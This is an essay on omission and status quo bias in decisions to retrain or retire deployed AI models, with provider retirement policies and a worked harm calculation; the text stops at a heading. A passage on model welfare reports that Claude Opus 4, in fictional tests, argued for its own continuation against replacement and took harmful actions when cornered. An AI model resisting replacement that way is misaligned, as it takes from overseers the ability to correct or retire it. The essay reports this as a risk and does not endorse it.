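# Debiasing and choice architecture for decisions to retrain or withdraw AI models

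## The decision to retrain or withdraw a model, and the biases that affect it

A company that has released an AI model must decide from time to time whether to leave it as it is, change it or withdraw it. Psychologists have found that people facing choices of this form often prefer to leave things alone, even when this can be expected to cause more harm. Several procedures exist to correct this bias: setting an end date at launch, making estimates from comparable past cases, asking the question in both directions, applying the reversal test and running a premortem. They are meant to improve the decision, which may still be to keep the model unchanged.

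### From launch to withdrawal

Deployment means making a trained model available to users, in a product such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Retraining means changing a deployed model's weights, the numerical values that training adjusts, to alter its behaviour or abilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Engineers first train the model on a broad set of ideal answers. They then have it produce its own answers, score these against several reward signals (correctness, safety and whether users like them) and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in roughly the model's first year.

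A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt did not alter the model's weights, so it was not retraining. Developers often have a partial remedy like this that takes little effort, and they can miss it if they debate only whether to retrain the model or leave it alone.

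Deprecation is the announcement, made while a model still works, that it will be withdrawn. Withdrawal, which providers usually call retirement, ends access. On Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists the status of its Claude models, a deprecated model has a retirement date and a recommended replacement, and every request to a retired model returns an error. A provider can withdraw a model without deleting it. Anthropic, for example, has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. Providers do not all use these terms in the same way. Microsoft, which sells access to many developers' models, uses "deprecated" in its documentation for a model that existing customers can still use, but in its API for a model that no longer works at all.

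### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

The provider decides whether to retrain or withdraw a model, since it runs the model on its own machines or licenses others to do so. Several groups inside the company may take part in the decision. OpenAI (2026) still calls its *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards that a deployment needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

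These checks apply to launches, where people have to make a decision because the model cannot be released until somebody approves it. Nothing forces a similar decision about a model already in service. If it has no end date, the default, meaning what happens when nobody decides anything, is that it keeps running. A retirement floor, a date before which the provider promises not to withdraw the model, leaves that default in place. Anthropic's floor for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 15 October 2026, and the model was still active in early December. Microsoft instead sets a retirement date automatically at launch, 18 months ahead.

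Customers, like providers, often take no action before a model is retired. Their software then switches to a replacement if the provider has arranged one, and otherwise stops working. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He estimates that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date. Among the late changes that human coders confirmed as genuine, 40% were repairs to a running product and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure. The sample leaves out projects whose owners never made the change, so it probably understates how often developers miss a shutdown date.

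### Omission bias and status quo bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer the current state because it is current, even if keeping it requires action. When a model has no end date, both biases favor leaving it alone, because doing so requires no action and preserves the current state. Observing that a team left a model alone therefore doesn't show which bias affected the decision, or whether either did.

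Early research also combined inaction with keeping the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, described the status quo option as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision", but doing nothing can also lead to change. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, separated the two with scenarios in which change occurs unless somebody acts. Their subjects preferred inaction even when it brought change, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for the status quo is reluctance to act. However, Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, later found a preference for the status quo that was independent of omission bias, and they cite work by Schweitzer in which each bias appeared without the other.

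A sunset date produces the same separation for an AI model. This is a date, fixed in advance, on which the provider withdraws the model unless someone decides to renew it, so inaction no longer keeps the model in service.

| Situation | Keeping the model takes | Withdrawing it takes | Omission bias favours | Status quo bias favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | nothing | a decision | keeping | keeping |
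| Sunset date in force | a decision to renew | nothing | withdrawal | keeping |
| Someone must choose either way | a decision | a decision | neither | keeping |

A sunset date therefore reverses the effect of omission bias but does not remove the bias. A manager who would never have signed an order to withdraw the model may now be just as unwilling to sign its renewal, because harm after a renewal will feel like harm that the manager caused. The same reluctance that would otherwise have kept a bad model running can now make the company lose a good one. Retraining still requires someone to act, so for a team that is reluctant to retrain, a sunset date can at most schedule a meeting where the subject comes up.

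### Debiasing and choice architecture

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) divides remedies for bias into debiasing and choice architecture, according to how they work. Debiasing uses training, warnings, feedback or a thinking procedure to change how the decision-maker thinks, and it requires that person's active effort. Choice architecture changes how a decision is set up or presented and requires no extra effort. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) calls both kinds debiasing but makes nearly the same distinction, between modifying the person and modifying the environment.

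The sunset date is a simple form of choice architecture because it changes the default. Framing inversion asks the decision-maker to consider the same options once as "withdraw?" and once as "renew?", then compares the answers. It is also choice architecture, since it changes only how the options are presented. If the same person must then explain why the two answers differ, the procedure includes an element of debiasing, and Fasolo and colleagues would class it as "dual".

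The remaining procedures are forms of debiasing. Taking the outside view means estimating from what happened in comparable past cases instead of from the details of the present one. In the reversal test, someone who rejects a change in one direction considers whether the opposite change would be good and, if not, why the present value is the best. Both resemble thinking strategies that Fasolo and colleagues list as debiasing, such as looking for similarities between cases and arguing against one's own first belief. In a premortem, people assume that a decision has already failed and write down why. Soll and colleagues call the idea behind it prospective hindsight and place it among the methods that modify the person.

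The classification matters in practice because the evidence is uneven. Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 100 experiments and listed status quo bias and other biases of inaction among those reduced by choice architecture and by combined interventions, but not among those reduced by debiasing alone. The review therefore offers no direct support for using the outside view, the reversal test or the premortem against these biases. This reflects a lack of tests rather than evidence that the techniques fail, and the review included only experiments from journals of at least average influence.

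Whoever designs a default must already know which option is better, or at least which is safer if nobody acts. That may be easy for a retirement savings plan, but people often disagree about it for a particular AI model three years after launch. Soll and colleagues describe an alternative called active choice, which sets no default and requires people to pick. A rule that somebody must sign either a renewal or a withdrawal would put the team in the bottom row of the table above, where omission bias favors neither option because both require action.

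### A running example

A hypothetical model handles 10 million conversations a month on a sensitive subject, such as users' health, and gives a harmful answer in 3% of them. The team responsible can leave it alone or retrain it. The team's engineers estimate a 90% chance that retraining will work.

| Option | Chance | Rate of harmful answers | Harmful answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | certain | 3% | 300,000 |
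| Retrain, and it works | 90% | 1% | 100,000 |
| Retrain, and it backfires | 10% | 6% | 600,000 |

The expected figure for retraining is 0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 600,000 = 150,000, half the figure for leaving the model alone. The team still prefers to leave it alone, and some of the staff object to retraining on welfare grounds.

Retraining would still be the better choice if the engineers had underestimated the chance of backfiring by a factor of almost four. If *p* is that chance, the expected figure is 100,000 + 500,000*p*, which reaches 300,000 only when *p* is 40%.

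We can also calculate how much weight the team must give to harm from its own action if it prefers to leave the model alone. If it treats every harmful answer from the retrained model as *w* times as bad as one from the unretrained model, leaving the model alone looks better only if 150,000*w* exceeds 300,000, so *w* must be more than 2. Reluctant subjects in a vaccination experiment that Baron and Ritov describe showed about that ratio. On average, they accepted a risk from the vaccine half as large as the risk they faced from the disease. If the team puts the extra weight only on the 300,000 harmful answers that a failed retraining would add to the present level, *w* must be more than 6.

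But omission bias is only one possible explanation. A team might dislike gambles and prefer a certain 300,000 to a one-in-ten chance of 600,000, or its members might not believe the 90% figure.

The arithmetic also leaves out many factors, some of which favour retraining. The most important is that a bad retraining can be undone. If the team notices the rise to 6% after one week of a four-week month and rolls back, a failed retraining produces 375,000 harmful answers that month instead of 600,000. The expected figure for retraining then falls to 127,500 that month and 120,000 in later months. Waiting also adds an expected 150,000 harmful answers each month, unless the team uses the time to learn something that improves the odds of success.

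Rollback helps only if somebody notices the problem, however, and that is harder than it looks from the clean percentages. OpenAI's standard tests and its trial on a small group of users looked good before the April 2025 update was released. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated the model's answers on mental health agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. If the hypothetical team's grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, a real fall from 3% to 1% will be measured as a fall from about 5% to about 3%, so a cut of two thirds will look like a cut of two fifths.

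The size of the improvement is realistic. A fall from 3% to 1% is a cut of 67%, and OpenAI estimated that its changes of October 2025 had reduced unwanted replies in such conversations by 65–80%. Those changes included product measures, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so retraining does not account for the whole reduction. The 10% chance of backfiring is an engineer's guess, with no comparable estimate to support it.

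Every harmful answer counts the same in the example, whether it is a careless remark or advice that puts someone in hospital, and harm outside the 10 million conversations is not counted. Retraining can change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. OpenAI's early assessment of the April 2025 failure was that several adjustments, which had each looked beneficial, may together have made the model flatter users.

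Changing a model also has transition costs, which arise even if the end result is better. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a 2026 study of users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, points out that people build up habits and expectations around a particular model, which may not carry over to a substitute that does the same job. The amount of work a withdrawal creates for programmers varies enormously. Kim found that moving to another model took a median of 6 added lines of code in simple applications and nearly 700 in applications built on a specially trained version of the old one.

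The table of outcomes doesn't include withdrawal. Withdrawal would bring this model's harmful answers to zero, but users would have their 10 million conversations elsewhere. If they all moved to a successor, withdrawal would lead to fewer harmful answers than retraining only if the successor's rate of harmful answers were below 1.5%.

The staff's welfare objection, that the model may have interests of its own and that altering it could wrong it, does not fit into the calculation. Anthropic lists risks to model welfare among the downsides of retiring its models, so this is not a fringe concern. But the figures cannot show whether a team member holds the view on good grounds or finds it persuasive mainly because it recommends doing nothing.

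## When reluctance to change a model is a bias and when it is a good reason

The team in the running example might be reluctant to retrain its model because of a bias, for a good reason, or both. Psychologists have solid evidence that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction. The evidence that this tendency changes what people choose is weaker, and researchers disagree about whether it is an error. Much of the research concerns vaccination, where a parent, like the team, must accept a small risk of causing harm to prevent a larger one.

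### Experiments on omission bias

For *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Subjects gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's chances of survival would accept any rate below 10. Most subjects named a rate well below 9. This group averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

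Baron and Ritov report that subjects became more reluctant to vaccinate when the story mentioned a "risk group" of children whom the vaccine could kill, although the overall risk stayed the same and parents could not test whether their child belonged to the group. Subjects became much less reluctant when told that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. A team that retrains a model has no such reassurance, because the new version may give a harmful answer to someone whom the old one would have answered safely. The team may find that harm harder to accept than the larger number of harms the new version prevents.

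Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, looked for the same pattern in parents' real choices about the whooping cough vaccine. They posted 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the vaccine, and 103 people replied. The 43 who had refused the vaccine for their children, or said they would, showed more omission bias on test questions than the others did (p = 0.004; a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000). The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how dangerous each person thought the vaccine was. But readers of such a magazine are not typical parents, and a single survey cannot establish whether the bias led people to refuse or whether they refused first and then reasoned in a way that justified it. Prospective studies, which measure the bias before parents act, avoid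 the second problem. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, are sceptical about the bias but acknowledge that it has predicted later vaccination in such studies.

The bias also appears outside medicine. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told 57 students about John, a tennis player due to face a champion in a final. John knows the champion is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing. In another, the champion orders it himself and John, who wants him to fall ill, says nothing. Thirty-seven students (65%) judged the silence less immoral than the recommendation, and only one judged it worse. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet, 68% judged the silence less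 bad and nobody judged it worse.

Spranca and colleagues accept that the distinction between acting and not acting usually makes sense. People who fail to act often don't know what will happen, while people who act usually intend the result. The researchers call the distinction a bias only when knowledge and intention are the same in both cases. The hypothetical team meets that condition because its engineers have estimated the harm from both leaving the model alone and retraining it.

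Another of their experiments is closer to the team's position because it offered a choice between two stated risks. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that danger but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. The 48 subjects rated both options from the viewpoints of a physician, a patient and a public health official. In 19 of 144 comparisons (13%), they preferred doing nothing, the riskier option. When the researchers swapped the two figures, subjects preferred the treatment, now the riskier option, in only 3 of 144. The bias was present, but most people chose the lower risk when they saw both figures side by side. Unlike a real team, they had nothing at stake and no reason to doubt the figures.

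Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online. Each participant read only one ending to each story, so nobody could compare acting with not acting. Participants still rated the harmful action as more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations (a moderate difference), and awarded the victim more compensation for it. But they also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more. The 1991 study had shown the endings together partly to prevent that inference, so some of the gap in the replication may reflect a reasonable guess about motives. Participants expected slightly more regret from the person who had done nothing, which does not fit the usual explanation that people avoid acting because they would regret it more.

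Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 21 samples in a meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022). The average effect was again 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished.

A manager who expects more criticism for a failed retraining than for leaving a bad model in place is probably right. When Spranca and colleagues asked students to act as jurors in the tennis case, 34 of the 57 would have made John pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet. Fear of blame can therefore be a realistic reason for a manager to do nothing, but it is a poor reason for the company, because protecting the manager from criticism does not help users who receive harmful answers.

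### Experiments on status quo bias

In one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, people chose among four ways of dividing a national road safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. Some saw the four options without labels, and others were told that one was the current policy. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated this question with two groups of 311 and 316 Americans. In both groups, the odds of choosing a particular division were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current policy as when another division was. The second group also tended to stay with a current investment and a current job, although many of the individual differences were too small to rule out chance.

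The replication found no consistent preference for the current option in a fourth question, about the colour of a car on order. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour and knows exactly what the change will bring. Someone considering a new job can imagine the cost of moving house and the chance of disliking the work, even if the question mentions neither. They could not test this explanation with their data. If it is right, some of what Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured was ordinary prudence, even though they had tried to word their questions to rule out transition costs.

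Real choices follow the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues describe research by Johnson and colleagues on car insurance in two American states. In Pennsylvania, where drivers started with the full right to sue and could give up part of it for a lower premium, 75% kept the full right. In New Jersey, where drivers started with a limited right and had to pay extra for the full one, only 20% did so. A driver who did nothing kept the existing policy, so the comparison cannot separate status quo bias from omission bias. The road safety question has the same weakness.

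### The dispute over whether omission bias is real

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that the vaccination studies had shown neither that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate nor that such reluctance would be a mistake. They gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice in which the disease and the vaccine were equally risky. A clear majority chose to vaccinate, whereas most should have refused if most people were averse to causing harm by acting. The regret people expected to feel if things went badly predicted their choices, and it led some towards the vaccine and others away from it.

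Part of Connolly and Reb's criticism was that asking for the highest acceptable death rate from a vaccine requires people to weigh probabilities against outcomes. Many people find this hard, so their answers may reflect confusion. Connolly and Reb asked a simpler question, how serious the symptoms were. According to Jiménez and colleagues, 60% of the participants rated the symptoms as equally serious whether the disease or the vaccine caused them, and only 8% rated the vaccine's side effects as worse.

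Connolly and Reb (2012) also objected to the word "bias", arguing in *Towards Interactive, Internet-based Decision Aid for Vaccination Decisions* that nobody had a basis for saying what an unbiased decision would be. Their objection is convincing when the two risks are equal, since neither choice is then wrong. It is weaker when one option is expected to cause half as much harm as the other, as retraining is in the running example. Even then, somebody who doubts the engineers' estimates may refuse to retrain without being biased.

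Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new experiments in which the bias appeared under methods they considered appropriate. They conceded that some of their subjects had the opposite tendency, action bias, and that the effect seemed to depend mainly on whether a person caused harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acted or did nothing. But they argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people have it. That seems right for a company in which one reluctant person can block a change.

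In their own experiment, Jiménez and colleagues asked 202 women to imagine a one-year-old child who had fallen ill after the mother decided either to vaccinate or not to vaccinate. Half read each version. The women rated the severity of 24 symptoms and later tried to recall them. Neither the ratings nor the recall depended on whether the vaccine or the disease was to blame. The researchers became sceptical that omission bias affects vaccination at all, but this goes further than their data. The women didn't choose whether to vaccinate, so the experiment could not reveal a reluctance to act. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a small or medium effect.

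Based on these studies, it is reasonable to check a team for omission bias, but not to assume it. None of the studies involved professionals deciding about a product, let alone an AI model.

Direct causation also distinguishes an AI company from a parent who declines a vaccine. The parent leaves a child exposed to a disease the parent did not create, whereas a company that leaves its model unchanged is still running the product that gives the harmful answers. Some philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and would defend the parent on those grounds. That defence hardly fits the company, because it causes the harm whichever version it runs.

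Connolly and Reb's work on regret may be more useful to a team than the argument about the name. In later experiments, they told participants how carefully a parent had made the decision. Participants then no longer expected more regret from acting than from not acting, and they expected less regret after a bad outcome if the parent had decided carefully. A team that follows a thorough procedure and writes down its reasons may therefore find it easier to retrain a model when the figures support it. Nobody in those experiments had a career at risk, though, so the effect may be weaker at work.

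### Good reasons for leaving a model alone

Reluctance to change is often sensible. A change can take more money or effort than it is worth, its result may be uncertain, and an option that has worked for some time has a track record that a new one lacks. These reasons all apply to AI models, but how much they matter depends on details that a team can usually find out.

Transition costs, which philosophers discuss alongside the reversal test, matter most when the model has little time left in use. Customers adapt their software to a new version once, while the benefit of fewer harmful answers continues every month. If the hypothetical team can roll back a failed retraining after a week, retraining prevents an expected 172,500 harmful answers in the first month and 180,000 in each later month, or about 2.15 million over a year. If the company already plans to withdraw the model in two months,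 the total is only 352,500, which may not justify the same work for customers.

Uncertainty about the new version is a strong reason to keep the old one only if the team might not notice a failure. Without a rollback, retraining was the better choice as long as the chance of backfiring was below 40%. With a rollback after one week, a failed retraining adds 75,000 harmful answers once, while a successful one prevents 200,000 every month. Retraining is then the better choice over one month unless the chance of backfiring exceeds 73%, and over a year unless it exceeds 97%. These figures assume that the extra harm in the bad week is of the same kind as before. A team whose monitoring might miss the problem for months has a much better case for waiting, but it also has a reason to improve its monitoring, which would help with any future update.

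How reasonable it is to fear a permanent loss depends largely on whether the company keeps the old weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The stated purpose is to avoid giving up any options irreversibly. Saving the old version before retraining serves the same purpose. But stored weights are of no use to a customer or outside researcher who cannot run them, and Anthropic lists lost research on past models as a separate downside of withdrawal. Harm to a user from a bad answer is also permanent, whichever version gave it.

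Users may rely on a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Anthropic acknowledges that each of its models has a distinct character and that some people find a specific one especially useful or compelling. A company can reduce the disruption to these users by giving notice and helping them move, so reliance is often a reason to make a change slowly. But it can also be a reason to make the change sooner. In the running example, the people who rely most on the model for health questions are also the most likely to get one of its harmful answers, and perhaps to act on it.

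### Possible harm to the model

Some people would leave a model alone for its own sake because they think it may have moral status, meaning that its interests would count in their own right, as many people think an animal's do. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of the downsides it lists, but argues for taking inexpensive precautions now because models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that deprecation and replacement affect. Besides preserving weights, it has promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expresses about the development and use of future models, though it has not promised to act on them.

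In a pilot of the interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its own retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. In response, Anthropic wrote a standard protocol and published a support page. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement in fictional test scenarios, especially if the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical option. Neither case is good evidence about welfare, because a model can produce statements about its preferences without experiencing anything. The cases do suggest that models differ, so an objection on welfare grounds should refer to the particular model.

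Anthropic's list concerns deprecation and replacement, while the staff in the running example object to retraining. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims cover both in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). They observe that altering or shutting down a being with moral status would raise serious ethical questions, and they conclude that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension.

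Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, argued in 2026 that this kind of concern is itself dangerous because models taught that their own welfare matters will become very hard to control. Anthropic also regards resistance to shutdown as a safety risk, but wants to reduce it by training models to respond better to the prospect of replacement and by retiring models in ways they are less likely to find troubling. The Claude Opus 4 tests show that the problem exists, but not which approach would reduce it.

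Suleyman's argument is mainly about what models learn in training. A team can accept it and still consider a model's possible interests when deciding whether to retrain, because the team need not train the model to care about those interests. But if a company publicly commits to considering them, developers may train later models on text that includes the commitment, so the company cannot entirely separate how it makes these decisions from what models learn.

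Concern for a model's welfare isn't always a reason to leave it alone, either. Anthropic raises the possibility that some aspects of a model's deployment or use might go against the model's interests. If a model can be harmed, continuing to run it for 10 million conversations a month might harm it too. Someone who worries about retraining for the model's sake, but has never asked whether its present work is bad for it, is counting only the harm from acting. Omission bias would produce this pattern, although the worry may still be correct.

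### Pressure to withdraw a model too soon

Developers also have reasons to withdraw models too early. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves, so it regards retiring old models as necessary, for now, to release new ones. The developer saves money by retiring a model, but much of the harm falls on other people, such as customers who must rewrite software, users who lose a model they liked and researchers who can no longer study it. A developer that considers only its own accounts will tend to withdraw models earlier than it would if it bore all of these losses itself.

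A new launch makes this harder to resist, because the successor needs computing capacity by a fixed date and the company already believes the successor is better. It may be better on average but worse on the task that matters. In the running example, a successor would improve on retraining only if its rate of harmful answers were below 1.5%, or below 1.2% if the team can roll back a failure. A team in a hurry to free its machines may assume the successor meets this standard without measuring it.

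Cost is a legitimate reason for withdrawing a model. Money spent on serving an old model cannot be spent on anything else, including safety work. A team can check whether its case depends on cost by asking whether it would still withdraw the model if somebody else paid to run it. If it would not, the team should compare the saving with an estimate of what users would lose, and look for cheaper ways to keep some access. Anthropic says it is exploring whether to keep selected models available to the public after retirement as it reduces the cost of doing so.

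### Testing the team's reasons

The team in the running example can test its objections in two steps. First, each person writes an objection as a quantity with a unit or as a checkable condition. Then the team imagines that the current model is finished but not yet released, and that the engineers are offering one more round of training with the same odds, including the 10% chance of a failure that the tests miss, and asks whether the objection would still count.

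If an objection to changing a model would also have applied before launch, it belongs in the comparison of the options, and the team should check that it isn't already there. If it applies only after launch, the person who raised it has to name something that deployment created, such as customers' software or users' habits. If nobody can, the objection is probably a product of bias.

| Objection to retraining | As a quantity or condition | Would it count before launch? | What to do with it |
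|---|---|---|---|
| It might backfire | A 10% chance of a 6% rate | Yes | Already in the calculation, so don't add it again |
| Customers will have to adapt | Hours of work, counted once | No, but deployment created the cost | Set it against the benefit over the model's remaining life |
| Users rely on the model | Share of their tasks that the new version does worse | No, but deployment created the reliance | Measure it, and reduce it with notice and support |
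| We could not go back | Has anyone failed to save the old weights? | Yes | Save them, and the objection no longer applies |
| It would be our fault | A weight of more than 2 on harm after retraining | No | Drop it, unless somebody can show a real difference in legal liability |
| It could wrong the model | The model has interests, and retraining damages them more than continued use does | Yes | Consider it separately, with reasons specific to this model |

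Liability is an exception because the law sometimes treats action and inaction differently. Baron and Ritov mention that American drug companies were liable for injuries from properly made compulsory vaccines but not for harm caused by their failure to produce a vaccine. If the company's lawyers expect a similar difference, they can estimate its cost, and the team can decide openly how much harm to users it would accept to avoid that cost.

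The welfare objection passes the second step, but the staff who raise it may have had no complaint when engineers were continually changing the model's weights before launch. They could explain this by saying that a finished model has stable preferences that a half-trained one lacked. That reply is coherent and does not depend on the model being in service, because it would apply equally to a finished model awaiting release. Someone who can say only that it feels wrong to change the model now gives the team much less to consider.

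People can also pass the test dishonestly, by inventing a large number for a drawback they had never thought about. Writing down the estimates before anyone calculates the total makes this harder. When the objection is about the model's welfare, no estimate of the probability that the model has interests is likely to persuade everyone, and some staff will refuse to weigh a wrong to the model against harmful answers to users. The team can still ask these staff what evidence about this model, or what change in how the engineers would retrain it, would lead them to withdraw the objection.

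## Setting an end date when a model is launched

When a model has no end date, nobody has to arrange a discussion about whether to keep it, so the team's reasons for keeping it may go untested. The provider can change this by setting a sunset date at launch, before customers depend on the model. Large providers already publish several kinds of retirement dates to manage computing capacity and help customers plan. Their record shows how end dates work in practice, but not whether they correct bias.

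### The end dates that providers use now

Microsoft's automatic 18-month retirement date comes closest to a sunset date. The 18 months start at general availability, when a model leaves preview and is ready for use in customers' products. Microsoft closes the model to new customers after 12 months, names a replacement 90 to 120 days before retirement, and emails existing customers at least 60 days before. On the retirement date, requests fail or go to the replacement, depending on the kind of service the customer bought. Microsoft tells customers who want more time that retirement dates "aren't extendable". It also reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" with shorter notice if a model has a security or compliance problem.

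Anthropic gives each active model an earliest retirement date, usually a year after launch and worded as "not sooner than". It also promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Deprecating a model doesn't always fix its retirement date. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 and in early December still listed its retirement date as "to be announced".

Google has moved away from setting retirement dates at launch. In November 2025 Google Cloud, which sells businesses access to Gemini models, told customers that a stable model was "typically released with a retirement date". By May 2026 it promised only to announce the date after releasing the next stable version. Later that month it listed two new models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, without retirement dates.

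OpenAI does not set an end date when it launches a model, but it promises developers a minimum notice period. It gives at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and image generators, and as little as two weeks for previews. It may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Some developers can pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown. These terms do not cover ChatGPT, where OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models on 13 February.

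| Provider | Fixed at launch | What must happen before withdrawal | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | End date, usually 18 months ahead | The date arrives | Microsoft withdraws the model |
| Anthropic | Retirement floor, about a year ahead | The floor passes and Anthropic gives 60 days' notice | The model keeps running |
| Google Cloud, 2025 terms | End date, about a year ahead | The date arrives | Google withdraws the model |
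| Google Cloud, 2026 terms | Usually nothing | Google releases a successor and then announces a date | The model keeps running |
| OpenAI | Nothing | OpenAI gives two weeks' to six months' notice | The model keeps running |

Withdrawal becomes the default under all of these designs once a provider has announced a firm date. Some of them require somebody to act first, and in those designs omission bias could keep a model in service.

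The companies are open about their purposes. Like Anthropic, Google cited capacity when it limited new access to its Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026. OpenAI told developers, in an email copied to its forum as *Deprecation notice*, that it was shutting down older models to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose between models. Microsoft presents its timeline as a planning aid for customers. None of them describes its dates as a check on its own staff's reluctance to withdraw a model. A provider that sets a date for reasons of capacity can reasonably move it when capacity changes, without asking whether the model is still good enough.

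### Whether the dates held

Google repeatedly changed its retirement dates, nearly always to later ones. In November 2025 Google Cloud gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a retirement date of 5 February 2026. By March it had changed this to 1 June, and on that day Google shut the model down on the Gemini API, its separate service for developers. In April Google Cloud moved the date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from 17 June 2026 to 16 October, according to its *Vertex AI release notes*. Ku and Siddiqui (2026) point out in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* that by late August the date had become 20 October. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, the date for an image model in the same family moved from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027.

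Google announced on 18 September that it would serve the 2.5 models on the Gemini API "until further notice". It deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later, on 2 November, and sent their traffic to newer models from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints Google's announcements.

GPT-4o has been available on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for well over 18 months. In June 2026 Microsoft listed all three main versions for retirement on 1 October, 22 to 29 months after their release, although it had already moved some customers off the two older ones in March. Microsoft adopted its 18-month rule after releasing GPT-4o, so this did not break a promise. As late as July 2025, it was setting a "not sooner than" date one year after launch. The 18-month rule also has exceptions. In the June schedule, GPT-5 had 18 months but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4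 and GPT-5.5 had only about 12, and many models with downloadable weights had no date.

Anthropic promised not to retire Claude Haiku 4.5 before October 2026, and the model is still available. Because Anthropic must give 60 days' notice, it cannot retire the model before February 2027. It withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.5 much sooner, deprecating it on 30 September 2026, a year and a day after the date in its version name, and retiring it two months later. The company may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently, but setting an earliest retirement date does not require it to record them.

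OpenAI may also have given less notice than it promises. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027. Three months is half its promised minimum, unless it counts these models as specialised variants, and it published no safety or compliance reason. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

A provider may still replace a model quickly when it has set no end date. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 with no retirement date and replaced it on the Gemini API in October. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks there before Google sent its traffic to a successor, and Google will do the same with Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after its launch on 13 October. A sunset date would have changed nothing in these cases. Customers who wanted stability needed a retirement floor, which is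 a date before which the provider will not withdraw the model. A provider can set both a floor and a later sunset date, after which it will keep the model only if it decides to.

### How customers respond to an end date

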